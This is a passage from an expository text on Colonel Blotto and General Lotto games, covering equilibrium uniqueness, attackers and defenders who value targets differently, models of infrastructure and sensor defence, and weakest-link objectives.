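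### Common values: one payoff and interchangeable strategies

Suppose a game with common values has two equilibria. In the first, the stronger player uses strategy P and the weaker player uses Q. In the second, they use P′ and Q′.

Suppose (P, Q) and (P′, Q′) are both equilibria, with the stronger player's strategy listed first. In the first equilibrium, the stronger player cannot gain by switching to P′, so P earns at least as much against Q as P′ does. In the second, the weaker player cannot gain by switching to Q. Because the payoffs always add up to 1, that switch cannot hurt the stronger player, so P′ earns at least as much against Q as against Q′. The stronger player's payoff is therefore at least as high in the first equilibrium as in the second. Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the reverse, so each player's payoff is the same in both equilibria.

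P and Q′ therefore also form an equilibrium, even though they come from different solutions. P holds the weaker player to the same payoff whatever that player does, and Q′ does the same to the stronger player. So a defender can use any equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the attacker has chosen.

### Marginals in the General Lotto game

In the General Lotto game with common values, each player has only one set of equilibrium marginals. Kovenock and Roberson prove this by looking at one battlefield at a time. A player can replace its bid distribution on a battlefield with any other that has the same average, without changing its bids elsewhere. In equilibrium, no such replacement can help, so the two players' bids on that battlefield must be an equilibrium of a General Lotto game with only that battlefield, where each player's budget is its average bid there. Earlier work had shown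 that this one-battlefield game has only one equilibrium if both averages are positive.

Both players' average allocations to each battlefield must be positive, because a player whose opponent never contests a battlefield could hold it with almost nothing and use the rest elsewhere. That leaves only the sizes of the averages, which depend on the two players' marginal values of budget. With common values, only one pair of marginal values uses up both budgets.

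Bichler and Ghosh point out that this result holds whether or not the game meets the coupling condition. But it applies to the General Lotto game, and the Blotto game can have other equilibrium marginals.

### Marginals in the Blotto game

A Blotto player faces fewer possible replies than a General Lotto player, because a Blotto opponent must stay within its budget every time, not just on average. Some strategies are therefore safe in the Blotto game but not in the General Lotto game.

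With equal budgets of 1 and three battlefields worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the General Lotto bids on the first battlefield are uniform from 0 to 1, and the game just meets the coupling condition. But a player can put its whole budget on the first battlefield every time. An opponent who bids less than 1 there loses half the total value, and one who bids 1 there ties on all three battlefields. This plan therefore guarantees half the total, which is the value of the game. In the General Lotto game, the same plan would lose almost everything, because the opponent could bid slightly more than 1 on the first battlefield and tiny amounts on the others in nearly every draw, and nothing in the remaining draws.

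Proofs that the marginals are unique in the Blotto game cover fewer cases. The first four rows of the table apply to three or more battlefields.

| Blotto game with common values | Equilibrium marginals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal values, b above 2/n | unique for both players | Roberson |
| Equal values, b from 1/(n−1) to 2/n | unique for the weaker player | Roberson |
| Equal budgets, no battlefield worth half the total or more | unique for both players | Kovenock and Roberson |
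| More than 2/b battlefields of each value | unique for both players | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Two battlefields | all known, often more than one set | Macdonell and Mastronardi |

The second row reflects the 2010 correction to Roberson's theorem. The counterexample with ten equal battlefields and b = 0.2 lies on the boundary of the coupling condition, where the largest value equals b/2. The game with values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 also lies on this boundary.

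With two battlefields, the stronger player often has a whole range of choices, such as the starting point p in Gross and Wagner's solution.

In other games that meet the coupling condition, such as the network with one crucial server, the General Lotto marginals give an equilibrium, but other marginals might too.

### Joint distributions

Even when the marginals are unique, they can usually be combined into complete allocations in many ways. For three equal battlefields, these include the disk, the hexagon, the snowflakes and Weinstein's lines. Schwartz and colleagues note that their games may also have solutions in which each group's share of the budget varies from draw to draw.

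These couplings all give the same average payoff but can differ in risk. In the example with six battlefields and b = 0.5, the stronger player bids in proportion to T on the first half of the value and to 1 − T on the second. The weaker player bids in proportion to S and 1 − S on the two parts of one random half. The weaker player then wins nothing with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 1/4.

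Suppose the weaker player instead picks one part from each half. Each part still has a 50% chance of being chosen, the bids have the same distributions, and the total is still 0.5. The weaker player wins the part in the first half if S > T, and the part in the second half if 1 − S > 1 − T, which means S < T. Apart from ties, exactly one of these is true, so the weaker player wins exactly 0.25 every time.

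The average is 0.25 in both cases, but an attacker who needs 0.5 to achieve anything would succeed a quarter of the time with the first coupling and never with the second. Neither player controls this risk alone, because it depends on how both combine their bids.

### When the players value battlefields differently

Suppose player A has a budget of 1 and values battlefield i at v_i, while player B has a budget of b and values it at w_i. Each player's values sum to 1, so a player's payoff is the fraction of its total value that it wins. The two payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so a change of strategy that doesn't help the player who makes it can still hurt the other. The argument for a unique payoff assumes this cannot happen, so it fails here.

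A game that is not constant-sum can still have unique equilibrium payoffs. For example, Roberson and Kvasov find that when unspent resources keep their value, the equilibrium marginals and payoffs are unique as long as the budgets are not too unequal. But when players value the battlefields differently, there can be several equilibria.

Kovenock and Roberson find all the equilibrium marginals of the General Lotto game when A values battlefield i at v_i and B values it at w_i. The method is the same as with common values, except that the prize on battlefield i is now worth v_i/λ_A to A and w_i/λ_B to B, where λ_A and λ_B are the multipliers on the players' budget constraints. Let γ = λ_A/λ_B. A bids more than B on average on battlefields where v_i/w_i > γ, and B bids more where v_i/w_i < γ. The player who bids more on average on a battlefield always bids a positive amount there, while the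 other player sometimes bids zero.

A high γ means that A's resources are scarcer than B's, relative to what each player has at stake. The players' expected gains on each battlefield depend on γ as follows.

| | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A fights harder | v_i − γw_i/2 | γw_i²/(2v_i) |
| B fights harder | v_i²/(2γw_i) | w_i − v_i/(2γ) |

As γ rises, both of A's expressions fall and both of B's rise. So if a game has equilibria with different values of γ, A prefers the one with the lowest γ and B prefers the one with the highest.

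### The equation for γ

The value of γ has to make both players spend exactly their budgets on average. Let m_i be the smaller of v_i and γw_i. On battlefield i, both players' positive bids are uniform from 0 to m_i/λ_A. A makes a positive bid with probability m_i/(γw_i) and B with probability m_i/v_i, and at least one of these probabilities is always 1.

A's average bid on the battlefield is therefore m_i²/(2λ_Aγw_i), and B's is m_i²/(2λ_Av_i). A's averages must add up to 1 and B's to b. Dividing one condition by the other removes λ_A and leaves

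γ × (sum of m_i²/v_i) = b × (sum of m_i²/w_i).

With common values, the two sums are equal, so γ = b is the only solution. With player-specific values, there is always at least one solution and may be several. Each solution gives one set of General Lotto marginals, and every General Lotto equilibrium comes from one of the solutions.

Kovenock and Roberson explain why there can be more than one equilibrium. When γ rises, the battlefields that A fights harder for become more competitive and both players commit more to them, while the others become less competitive and receive less from both. These changes can cancel out for both players at once, so the budgets balance again at a different γ.

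The formula for m_i changes only where γ equals one of the ratios v_i/w_i. Between two neighbouring ratios, the equation is a cubic, so it has at most three solutions. Perchet and colleagues conclude that a game with n battlefields has at most 3n + 3 solutions.

### An example with three equilibria

Suppose a hospital and a thief have equal budgets and compete over four systems. The hospital cares most about scheduling and the pharmacy, and the thief cares most about billing and staff records.

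| System | Value to the hospital (A) | Value to the thief (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pharmacy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Billing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Staff records | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The ratio v_i/w_i is 4 for the first two systems and 1/4 for the others. For γ between 1/4 and 4, m_i is 0.1γ for the first two and 0.1 for the others. The equation becomes

γ(0.05γ² + 0.2) = 0.2γ² + 0.05,

which simplifies to

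(γ − 1)(γ² − 3γ + 1) = 0.

The only solutions are γ = 1 and γ = (3 ± √5)/2 (about 0.382 and 2.618). In the table, a system is contested when the player who values it less makes a positive bid.

| | γ ≈ 0.382 | γ = 1 | γ ≈ 2.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid on scheduling or the pharmacy | 0.369 | 0.800 | 0.965 |
| Chance that the thief contests each of them | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.655 |
| Highest bid on billing or staff records | 0.965 | 0.800 | 0.369 |
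| Chance that the hospital contests each of them | 0.655 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| Hospital's payoff | 0.827 | 0.725 | 0.548 |
| Thief's payoff | 0.548 | 0.725 | 0.827 |

At γ ≈ 2.618, the thief commits about 63% of its budget on average to scheduling and the pharmacy, which it hardly values. The hospital has to commit about 96% of its own budget to defending them, so it can rarely challenge the thief for billing and staff records. The thief can therefore hold billing and staff records with the remaining 37% of its budget while it keeps attacking scheduling and the pharmacy. Each player's behaviour makes the other's worthwhile. At γ ≈ 0.382 the roles are reversed, and at γ = 1 both players concentrate on what they value most.

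The number of equilibria depends on how strongly the players disagree. If each player valued its two favourites three times as much as the other systems, instead of four times, γ = 1 would be the only solution.

### Checking that these are also Blotto equilibria

So far, the three solutions are only equilibria of the General Lotto game. For each solution, Perchet and colleagues show that players with fixed budgets can couple the bids if and only if

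max m_i ≤ λ_A b.

This means that no bid range may extend beyond the smaller budget. Here b is 1, and all three solutions pass.

| γ | Largest m_i | λ_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.382 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 2.618 | 0.262 | 0.271 |

The same paper's simpler test cannot settle this case, because it requires the typical relative difference between the players' values to be below 1, and here it is 1.5.

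When γ = 1, for example, the hospital can use Bichler and Ghosh's sampler. In half of the draws, it divides its whole budget of 1 between scheduling and the pharmacy, giving each between 0.2 and 0.8. In the other half, it divides the whole budget among scheduling, the pharmacy, and either billing or staff records.

The Blotto game may have other equilibria too. Bichler and Ghosh note that the equation finds only those with General Lotto marginals.

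With player-specific values, the largest value alone does not determine whether the bids can be coupled. Suppose the budgets are equal and there are three battlefields, worth 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 to A and 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 to B. No battlefield is worth half the total to either player, so the coupling condition for common values would hold for either set of values. But each player needs little of its budget to hold the battlefield that only it values highly, so both commit more to the first. The only solution is γ = 1, and bids on the first battlefield range up to about 1.57 times each player's budget. By Kovenock and Roberson's results, the Blotto game then has no equilibrium with General Lotto marginals.

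### Are several equilibria unusual?

Kovenock and Roberson give an example with five equilibria. The budgets are again equal, and battlefields making up 10% of the total value are worth the same to both players. Each of the others is worth nine times as much to one player as to the other, with half favouring each player. As γ rises from about 0.16 to 6.24 across the five equilibria, A's payoff falls from 0.926 to 0.538 and B's rises by the same amount. In a version with twenty battlefields, no bid range exceeds half a budget, so all five are also Blotto equilibria.

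Kovenock and Roberson also show that if the budgets and values change slightly, the equilibria move a little but remain separate. They conclude that multiple equilibria should not be seen as an anomaly.

Small disagreements cannot produce very different equilibria, however. Perchet and colleagues prove that every solution lies between

b/(sum of w_i²/v_i) and b × (sum of v_i²/w_i).

Both sums are 3.25 for the hospital and the thief, so γ can be anywhere from about 0.31 to 3.25. If the players' values differed by about 10% on each battlefield, both sums would be about 1.01. Every solution would then be within about 1% of b and give almost the same payoffs.

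In security, attackers and defenders could plausibly value the same battlefields very differently. Schwartz and colleagues mention industrial espionage, in which the victim's losses do not necessarily match the attacker's gains. They expected their results for common values to extend straightforwardly to such cases. The all-pay auction method does extend, but the payoffs need not be unique.

### What a defender can still guarantee

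In a game with several equilibria, the hospital cannot just choose the one it prefers. Suppose it plays its strategy from the equilibrium at γ ≈ 0.382, where it would get 0.827, while the thief plays its strategy from the equilibrium the thief prefers, at γ ≈ 2.618. Each player then neglects the systems it values most to put pressure on those the other values most, and both get only about 0.482, less than either gets in any of the three equilibria. If each instead played its strategy from the equilibrium the other prefers, both would get about 0.789, but either could then gain by changing strategy.

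The hospital is also at risk if it has misjudged the attacker. Suppose it uses its strategy from γ = 1 against a saboteur who wants only to do as much harm to the hospital as possible. The saboteur can place tiny bids on billing and staff records, which the hospital leaves undefended 75% of the time, and take 0.15 of the hospital's total value on average. It can take another 0.5 by spending almost all of its budget on scheduling and the pharmacy. The hospital is left with 0.35, less than half of the 0.725 it would get in equilibrium.

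The strategies from the other two equilibria are not safe either. The one from γ ≈ 2.618 leaves the hospital with about 0.405 against a saboteur. The one from γ ≈ 0.382, which gives the hospital its highest equilibrium payoff, leaves it with only about 0.113.

With common values, an attacker can hurt the defender only by raising its own payoff, which it cannot do by deviating from the equilibrium. With player-specific values, an attacker may be able to hurt the defender without gaining anything itself, so an equilibrium strategy protects the defender only against attackers who behave as the equilibrium assumes.

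The hospital can still guarantee itself at least 0.5 of its value against any attacker with the same budget by ignoring the thief's values and playing as if the attacker shared its own. It then bids uniformly from 0 to 0.8 on each of scheduling and the pharmacy, and from 0 to 0.2 on each of billing and staff records, coupling the bids so that they always add up to 1. With this strategy, the hospital gets exactly 0.5 against any attacker who wastes none of its budget, compared with 0.548 in its worst equilibrium and 0.827 in its best.

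The same approach works for any defender that has the larger budget and values no target at more than half of the total. The defender is then guaranteed 1 − b/2 and needs to know only its own values for the targets.

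## How is the defence of infrastructure turned into a Blotto game?

To model the defence of infrastructure as a Blotto game, an analyst must decide what the targets are, what resource the two sides allocate, and how their budgets compare. The analyst must also derive the targets' values from the physical system, because a pressure sensor or the computer that runs a subway station has no ready-made value.

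Each target has to be something the defender can lose separately, because the payoff is a sum over targets. If breaking into one device automatically gives the attacker the ten devices behind it, all eleven count as one target.

The resource must be divisible, and the side that commits more of it must win the contest. Common choices are money, computing power and staff time. The two budgets must also be scaled so that a unit is equally effective for both sides. If the attacker needs three units to undo the protection that one unit gives the defender, the analyst divides the attacker's budget by three before calculating b.

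Two studies by overlapping teams show in detail how the defence of infrastructure is turned into a Blotto game. Both assume values of b instead of estimating them. In the simplest solution the attacker's share is b/2, so a 10% error in b causes a 10% error in the predicted loss.

### What a node in a smart city is worth

*A Colonel Blotto Game for Interdependence-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems Security in Smart Cities* (Ferdowsi, Saad and colleagues, 2016) models a city system, such as a power grid or a subway, with nine pieces of physical equipment, each controlled by its own computer. The defender spreads firewalls and anti-malware software over the nine computers, or nodes, and the attacker spreads malware over them.

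The calculation of a node's value starts with the number of people who depend on it. Let h_i be node i's share of all human interaction in the system. The system has one central node with a share of 0.267, three main nodes with 0.133 each, and five ordinary nodes with 0.067 each.

The model then adds the damage that a node's failure does elsewhere, which has two parts:

- In the physical network, the flow that the failed node carried moves to nearby links in proportion to their spare capacity, until they are full. The damage to another node is the fraction of its flow that it loses.
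- In the computer network, messages have to take longer routes. The damage is the relative increase in the total length of the shortest paths between nodes, plus a small constant because the remaining computers have more work to do.

The weighted average of the two, v_ji, measures the effect of node i's failure on node j. Node i's value to the defender, g_i, is its share h_i plus the sum of v_ji × h_j over every other node j, scaled so that the values of all nodes sum to 1.

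Suppose the failure of one ordinary node would also disrupt 0.1165 of the human interaction elsewhere. Its value rises from 0.0667 to (0.0667 + 0.1165)/1.1165, or about 0.164, and the same division slightly reduces the other values. An ordinary node can therefore be worth more than a main one.

### An attacker who does not know the connections

The attacker in this model sees how many people each node serves but not how the nodes affect one another. It values node i at h_i, while the defender values it at g_i, so the game has player-specific values. The defender's budget is 2.5 times the attacker's, so the budget ratio b is 0.4.

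Ferdowsi and colleagues compare three cases, in each of which the connections raise the value of one node. The attacker's payoff is 0.2 throughout.

| Node whose value rises | Its value to the attacker | Its value to the defender | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0.800 |
| central node | 0.267 | 0.328 | 0.803 |
| one main node | 0.133 | 0.218 | 0.808 |
| one ordinary node | 0.067 | 0.164 | 0.813 |

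They attribute the largest gain to the defender's values becoming more even. The General Lotto formulas give a different explanation. When the defender fights harder on every node, as it does here, its payoff is

1 − b/(2S), where S is the sum of h_i²/g_i.

This reproduces every payoff in the table. S is 1 when the two sides agree about every node, and it grows as they disagree more. The defender gains when the attacker misjudges the nodes, whether or not the values are even. In the second row, the payoff rises even though the defender's values are less even than the attacker's. If both sides gave all nine nodes the same value, the payoff would be 0.8 again.

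Treating ignorance as a difference in values is also a problem because the attacker's bids in this equilibrium depend on g_i, which it is not supposed to know. When one ordinary node is secretly important, the attacker contests it only 15% of the time and each of the others 42% of the time. An attacker who did not know about the connections would have no reason to treat that node differently.

The defender's bids depend on the attacker's values. Its bid on node i is uniform from 0 to 2h_i, so on average it bids no more on the secretly important node than on any other ordinary one. This is risky if the attacker has learned about the connections, because it could bid 0.133 on the important node, enough to win it every time, and the remaining 0.267 on the central node, winning it half the time. The defender's payoff would then be about 0.717, whereas it could guarantee 0.8 by bidding according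 to its own values. Relying on the attacker's ignorance therefore gains the defender 0.013 if the attacker is ignorant, but could lose it about 0.083 if not.

### Sensors in linked power, gas and water networks

*Colonel Blotto Game for Secure State Estimation in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure* (Ferdowsi, Saad and Mandayam, 2017) treats groups of sensors as the targets. Operators cannot measure everything in a network, so they estimate its condition with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model's predictions with noisy sensor readings. An attacker who alters the readings can make the estimate wrong.

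The simulated system has ten generators, of which six burn natural gas and four need a flow of water. Eleven gas pipelines and eleven water pipelines supply them and other customers. The gas compressors and water pumps need electricity. When the researchers raised the power demand at one generator, conditions in the gas and water pipelines changed too.

The sensors form 32 clusters, and each cluster reports to its own central node. The attacker must break a cluster's protection, such as its encryption, before altering its readings. The resource on both sides can be computing power, bandwidth or money, and whoever commits more of it to a cluster wins that cluster.

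A cluster of sensors is worth the largest error that an attacker could cause by altering its readings without setting off an alarm. The alarm sounds when readings differ too much from the filter's predictions. Ferdowsi and colleagues consider a single, sudden change in the readings and limit how much the attack may change the statistical distribution of the filter's prediction errors.

Because the network is stable, the effects of one change fade. The estimation error peaks in the first or second time step, and the signal that might trigger the alarm peaks within the first three. Each cluster's value therefore comes from a manageable optimization problem, which finds the change that maximizes the squared error while keeping the signal below the limit. Dividing each cluster's result by the total makes the values sum to 1. The attacker and the defender share these values, so the game is constant-sum.

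Adding up the clusters' values only approximates the damage from losing several of them. The calculation lets the attacker use the whole alarm limit on each cluster, but in a real attack on several clusters, the limit would apply to all the changes together. The changes could also reinforce or cancel one another.

### What the simulations found

The researchers use the General Lotto solution for common values, which predicts that the attacker will compromise 10% of the clusters at b = 0.2. In 50 simulated attacks, the attacker compromised 11% on average. This supports the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real attacks, because the simulated players drew their bids from the distributions assumed in the solution.

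A more useful test replaced the defender's strategy with a fixed plan that divides the budget among the clusters in proportion to their value. As in the server example, an attacker who can predict this plan wins almost twice as much as against the random strategy. Ferdowsi and colleagues report that randomizing protects the clusters at least 50% better, close to the halving of losses that the theory predicts. In their abstract, they extend the claim to any non-strategic plan, although they tested only this fixed plan for the defender. When the attacker used the fixed plan instead, the defender could protect almost every cluster.

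They also tested what happens if the defender protects only the gas network's sensors, which hold 38% of the total value. At b = 0.25, the average error in one of the gas network's variables rose 2.6-fold, from 0.18 to 0.47. Estimates for the gas network depend on readings from the power and water networks, so protecting the gas sensors alone is not enough.

The paper's theory predicts that the loss increases 2.86 times, but this appears to be an underestimate because the theory assumes that neither side bids on the unprotected clusters and that they split the value. An attacker could take all of these clusters with tiny bids, and its share of the total value would then be about 0.67, more than five times the 0.125 it wins when the defender protects everything.

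### Do these solutions respect a fixed budget?

Both studies aim to solve a Blotto game with fixed budgets, but their formulas come from the General Lotto game. The smart-city paper cites Kovenock and Roberson for "a general solution for the continuous Blotto game with asymmetric battlefields". Asymmetric here means that some battlefields are worth more than others.

Kovenock and Roberson give a complete solution for the General Lotto game. For fixed budgets, they prove only that this solution carries over when there are enough battlefields of each kind. Two battlefields are of the same kind if neither player values one more than the other. With common values and b = 0.4, there must be at least five of each kind. The city has five ordinary nodes but only three main nodes and one central node, so the proof does not cover it.

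That requirement is sufficient but not necessary. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* gave the exact test several years after both studies. When the defender fights harder on every target, the attacker's value for each target must be at most b/2.

| Game | b | Limit on values, b/2 | Largest value | Can both players use the bids? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart city | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.267 | no |
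| Sensor clusters | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.066 | yes |
| Sensor clusters | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.066 | yes |
| Sensor clusters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.066 | yes |
| Sensor clusters | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.066 | no |

In the smart-city game, the attacker's strategy requires bids of up to 0.53 on the central node, but its whole budget is 0.4. If both players value the nodes the same way, the defender can still use its own strategy to limit the attacker's share to 0.2. The attacker can guarantee 0.147 by ignoring the central node, because the other eight nodes pass the test on their own. Its share is therefore between 0.147 and 0.2.

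According to the sensor study, the General Lotto solution also solves the Blotto game if there are enough clusters, every value is below b/2, and the values satisfy a further condition on their common multiples. The b/2 limit is essentially the coupling condition, which is sufficient on its own.

But the argument for it has gaps. It relies on Thomas's polygon construction, which doesn't provide a strategy for a weaker attacker. The paper's joint distributions also amount to drawing each bid independently, so with 32 equal clusters the defender's bids would typically total about 0.1 more or less than its budget.

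For the simulations, the researchers checked only the condition on whole-number multiples, not the limit of b/2. At b = 0.05, no set of values could have met that limit, because at least one of the 32 clusters must be worth 1/32 (about 0.031) or more. The effect on the results may be small, since Roberson's formula would give the attacker 0.023 instead of 0.025 if all the clusters had the same value.

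A single valuable target can make the General Lotto game a much less accurate approximation. Paarporn and Marden suggest that the approximation is accurate with ten or more battlefields, and illustrate this with battlefields of equal value. Suppose one target is worth 0.7, thirty minor targets share the other 0.3, and b is 0.5. The defender can secure the main target by bidding slightly more than 0.5 on it, and still nearly match the attacker's budget on the others. The attacker's share is then at most about 0.15, while the General Lotto formula gives 0.25.

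### Cloud storage, radio jamming and shared budgets

Other researchers have applied the same model to resources that are easier to move. *Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Dynamic Cloud Storage* (2018) covers attackers who stay hidden in a system and steal data over a long period. The defender and the attacker divide their processors among storage devices. The paper derives conditions under which equilibria exist, and uses them to show how data protection depends on the number of devices, the amount of data on each, and the number of processors. The game is also repeated, so the defender can take into account how the attacker divided its processors in the previous round.

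*Jamming in the Internet of Things* (2016) models an access point that communicates with many small devices and divides its transmission power among radio channels, while a jammer divides interfering power among the same channels. The access point tries to keep its signal above a fixed multiple of the interference and background noise on as many channels as possible. This is close to the usual Blotto rule that the higher bid wins, except that the noise gives the jammer a small head start. No pair of fixed power allocations is stable, so the access point has to randomize how it divides its power.

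In *Smart City Defense Game*, Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis (2022) measure the resource in money and split the defence between two agencies. An emergency service protects physical sites, while an information agency protects social media and alert systems from disinformation. A terrorist organization attacks both kinds of target at once. The agencies can transfer money to each other if neither ends up worse off.

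An agency might give part of its budget to another even if it gets nothing in return. Suppose two agencies each protect many equal targets with a total value of 1. The first has a budget of 1, the second has 0.5, and the attacker has 0.5. If the attacker spends everything against the first agency, it wins 0.25, and against the second it wins 0.5, so it attacks only the second. If the first agency gives the second 0.2, the attacker can win 0.31 from the first or 0.36 from the second, so it still attacks only the second. The second agency then loses 0.36 instead of 0.5, and the first still loses nothing.

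Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis find the equilibrium transfers for every combination of budgets and confirm the solution with Lean, a program that checks proofs. In their results, the agencies successfully defend at least as many targets with transfers as without them.

### What the model recommends to an operator

Defenders often rank targets by value and secure them in order until the budget runs out. In the smart-city example with common values, such a defender bids 0.4, the attacker's entire budget, on the central node and again on one main node. The remaining 0.2 goes to a second main node, and the other six nodes get nothing. The attacker can then win the second main node with slightly more than 0.2 and the six unprotected nodes with tiny bids.

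| Defender's plan | Most the attacker can win |
|---|---|
| Secure the most valuable nodes in order | 0.60 |
| Give each node a fixed amount equal to its value | 0.33 |
| Vary each node's amount at random from 0 to twice its value | 0.20 |

The random plan is easy to carry out here because the nodes can form three groups of equal value:

- the central node and one ordinary node
- two main nodes and one ordinary node
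- one main node and three ordinary nodes.

The operator can use the strategy for three equal battlefields on these groups, then divide each group's share among its nodes in proportion to their values. If the first group gets 0.1 and the other two get 0.43 and 0.47, the central node receives 0.08 and its partner 0.02. The main nodes receive between 0.17 and 0.19 each, and the other ordinary nodes about 0.09 each.

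On average, the central node receives twice as much as a main node and four times as much as an ordinary one. In this draw, it receives less than a main node despite being the most valuable, which might alarm an operator. This variation, which sometimes leaves the node weak, makes the outcome of an attack on it uncertain. The plan is suitable only if the operator can tolerate losing any single node. If one breach is decisive, a different objective applies.

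The operator must also keep each draw hidden and make new ones regularly. In the sensor study, Ferdowsi and colleagues interpret the probabilities as how often the defender uses each allocation over a long period. Processor time and patrols are easy to reassign, but installed equipment is not, and an attacker may be able to find out where it is. Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis note that when the attacker can see the defences before choosing its targets, researchers generally use games in which the players move in turn.

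## What changes when one breach can bring down the whole network?

In all the games so far, the defender's payoff is a sum over targets, so losing one doesn't change the value of the others. In some systems, though, losing one part can mean losing everything. A pipeline with one ruptured section delivers nothing, and an intruder who gets into one laptop may be able to reach every machine in the office.

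The defender's average share of the value doesn't show how often such a system fails. Suppose the attacker has a tenth of the defender's budget. In the General Lotto game with additive values, each target falls 5% of the time, so the defender keeps 95% of the value on average. With forty targets that fall independently, however, at least one falls 87% of the time. The additive strategies are also designed for an attacker who gains from every breach, whereas an attacker who needs only one gains nothing from a second.

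The defender has a *weakest-link objective* and must hold every target to succeed, while the attacker has a *best-shot objective* and needs to win only one. The targets have no values of their own. The defender's payoff is 1 if the system survives and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the probability of survival.

In the reverse case, the attacker must take every target and the defender needs to hold only one. For example, someone who wants to destroy a file with copies in several data centres must destroy every copy. The defender now has the best-shot objective and the attacker has the weakest-link objective.

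Objectives between these extremes are harder to analyse. When players compete for a majority of the battlefields, researchers have exact solutions only for three battlefields. In their 2010 survey, Kovenock and Roberson explain the simplest case, where budgets are equal and fixed. Neither player can win all three battlefields against an opponent who spends everything, so one player wins two and the other wins one, and the additive strategies are still optimal.

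### Why each target multiplies the attacker's budget

Paarporn and Marden give the solution of the weakest-link game when budgets hold only on average. With n targets, the defender's payoff is what it would get in a single contest against an attacker with n times the budget. If the defender's budget is 1 and the attacker's is b, the probability of survival is

1 − nb/2 if nb is at most 1, and 1/(2nb) if nb is larger.

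Swapping the players' roles gives the solution to the mirror-image case. The table compares the three objectives for an attacker with a tenth of the defender's budget.

| Defender's payoff at b = 0.1 | 10 targets | 40 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding every target | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Average share of the value, with additive values | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chance of holding at least one target | 0.995 | 0.999 |

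When nb is at most 1, the defender draws one random amount, uniform from 0 to 2/n, and puts that same amount on every target. The attacker does nothing with probability 1 − nb. Otherwise it picks one target at random and bids an amount drawn from the same distribution. With ten targets and b = 0.1, the attacker always attacks, both sides' bids on the chosen target range from 0 to 0.2, and each side wins half the time.

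The attacker bids on only one target because all the targets have the same protection. An attack succeeds exactly when its largest bid exceeds that common level of protection, so smaller bids elsewhere don't help. A single bid of y succeeds with probability at most ny/2, so an attacker who spends b on average succeeds at most nb/2 of the time.

The defender doesn't know which target the attacker will strike. Each is equally likely, so a unit of protection raises the network's chance of survival by nb/2 wherever the defender puts it, up to 2/n units on any one target. If the defender's total protection averages 1, that chance can't exceed 1 − nb/2. The attacker's budget b is multiplied by n because the defender has to match each unit of attack on all n targets.

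With forty targets, nb is 4, and the defender doesn't have enough resources to compete all the time. It leaves every target unprotected with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it draws an amount between 0 and 0.2 and puts that amount on each of the forty targets. The attacker always strikes one random target with a bid between 0 and 0.2. When the defender competes, it wins half the time, so the system survives one time in eight.

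Giving up three times out of four is better for the defender than the obvious alternatives. If the defender put 0.025 on each target, the attacker could bid slightly more than that on any one of them and win every time. If the defender gave ten random targets 0.1 each, the attacker could succeed with tiny bids on all forty, because thirty would be undefended.

To survive 95% of the time, the defender needs 100 times the attacker's budget with ten targets and 400 times with forty. With additive values, ten times is enough to keep 95% of the value, however many targets there are. Reducing the number of targets therefore helps the defender here, though not in the additive model. An operator with ten times the attacker's budget who closes twenty of forty entry points raises the chance of survival from 1/8 to 1/4, the same gain as doubling its budget.

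### Whose budget has to be flexible?

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that budgets hold only on average. With fixed budgets, a defender with ten targets could match the attacker's whole budget of 0.1 on every target, as in Roberson's solution for very small budgets, and be safe every time. In the General Lotto game the same system survives only half the time, because the attacker can use less than 0.1 on some strikes and up to 0.2 on others.

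With forty targets and fixed budgets, the defender is no longer safe. The attacker can put its whole budget of 0.1 on one random target, and the defender can match that on only ten of the forty, so the network's chance of survival is at most 1/4.

When nb is at most 1, only the attacker's flexibility matters. The chance that at least one target falls never exceeds the sum of the chances for the individual targets, however the defender's bids are related. The defender can therefore use any coupling with the same marginals instead of bidding a common amount on every target, including a coupling that totals exactly 1 in every draw, and still hold the attacker to nb/2. An analyst then needs to ask whether the attacker can save up for a larger strike. A criminal group that waits months between attacks probably can, but one with a fixed number of hijacked computers may not.

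When nb is greater than 1, the defender also needs to be able to vary its spending. Under the plan for forty targets, it spends nothing most of the time and up to eight times the budget on other occasions, which is impossible for an agency with a permanent staff. Against an attacker who can save up, a defender with a fixed budget survives at most one time in eight.

### If the higher bid only improves the odds

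A single strike is the best attack when the higher bid always wins, but not in every kind of contest. Kovenock and Roberson compare this case with Clark and Konrad's 2007 solution for the rule in Friedman's game, where a player's chance of winning is its share of the two bids. Neither side has a budget, so each pays for what it uses and weighs that cost against what success is worth to it.

As in Friedman's game, neither side randomizes. The attacker bids the same amount on every target. Spreading the attack is worthwhile because a small bid has a fair chance of success wherever the defender's bid is also small. Suppose there are ten targets and the system is worth ten times as much to the defender as a breach is to the attacker. Each target then holds with probability 10/11, and all ten hold 39% of the time. If the higher bid always won, the same system would survive 50% of the time.

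### Different defences against different attacks

A company may face phishing, malware and ransomware, any one of which could compromise it. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) treats each type of attack as a target. The attacker has a separate budget for each type. The defender has several resources, such as staff training and scanning software, and a table of weights specifies how well each resource works against each attack. Both sides' budgets limit only the average amount they allocate.

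They derive upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance of success. With two types of attack, the bounds coincide and give an exact solution. Their numerical results suggest that the bounds are also tight with more types.

If each defence works against only one type of attack, the earlier formula still applies, but nb becomes the sum of the attacker-to-defender budget ratios for each type. Suppose the attacker has 0.1 for phishing and 0.1 for malware, while the defender has 0.8 for training against phishing and 0.2 for malware scanning. The ratios are 0.125 and 0.5, and the company survives 69% of the time. If the defender had 0.5 for each, it would survive 80% of the time.

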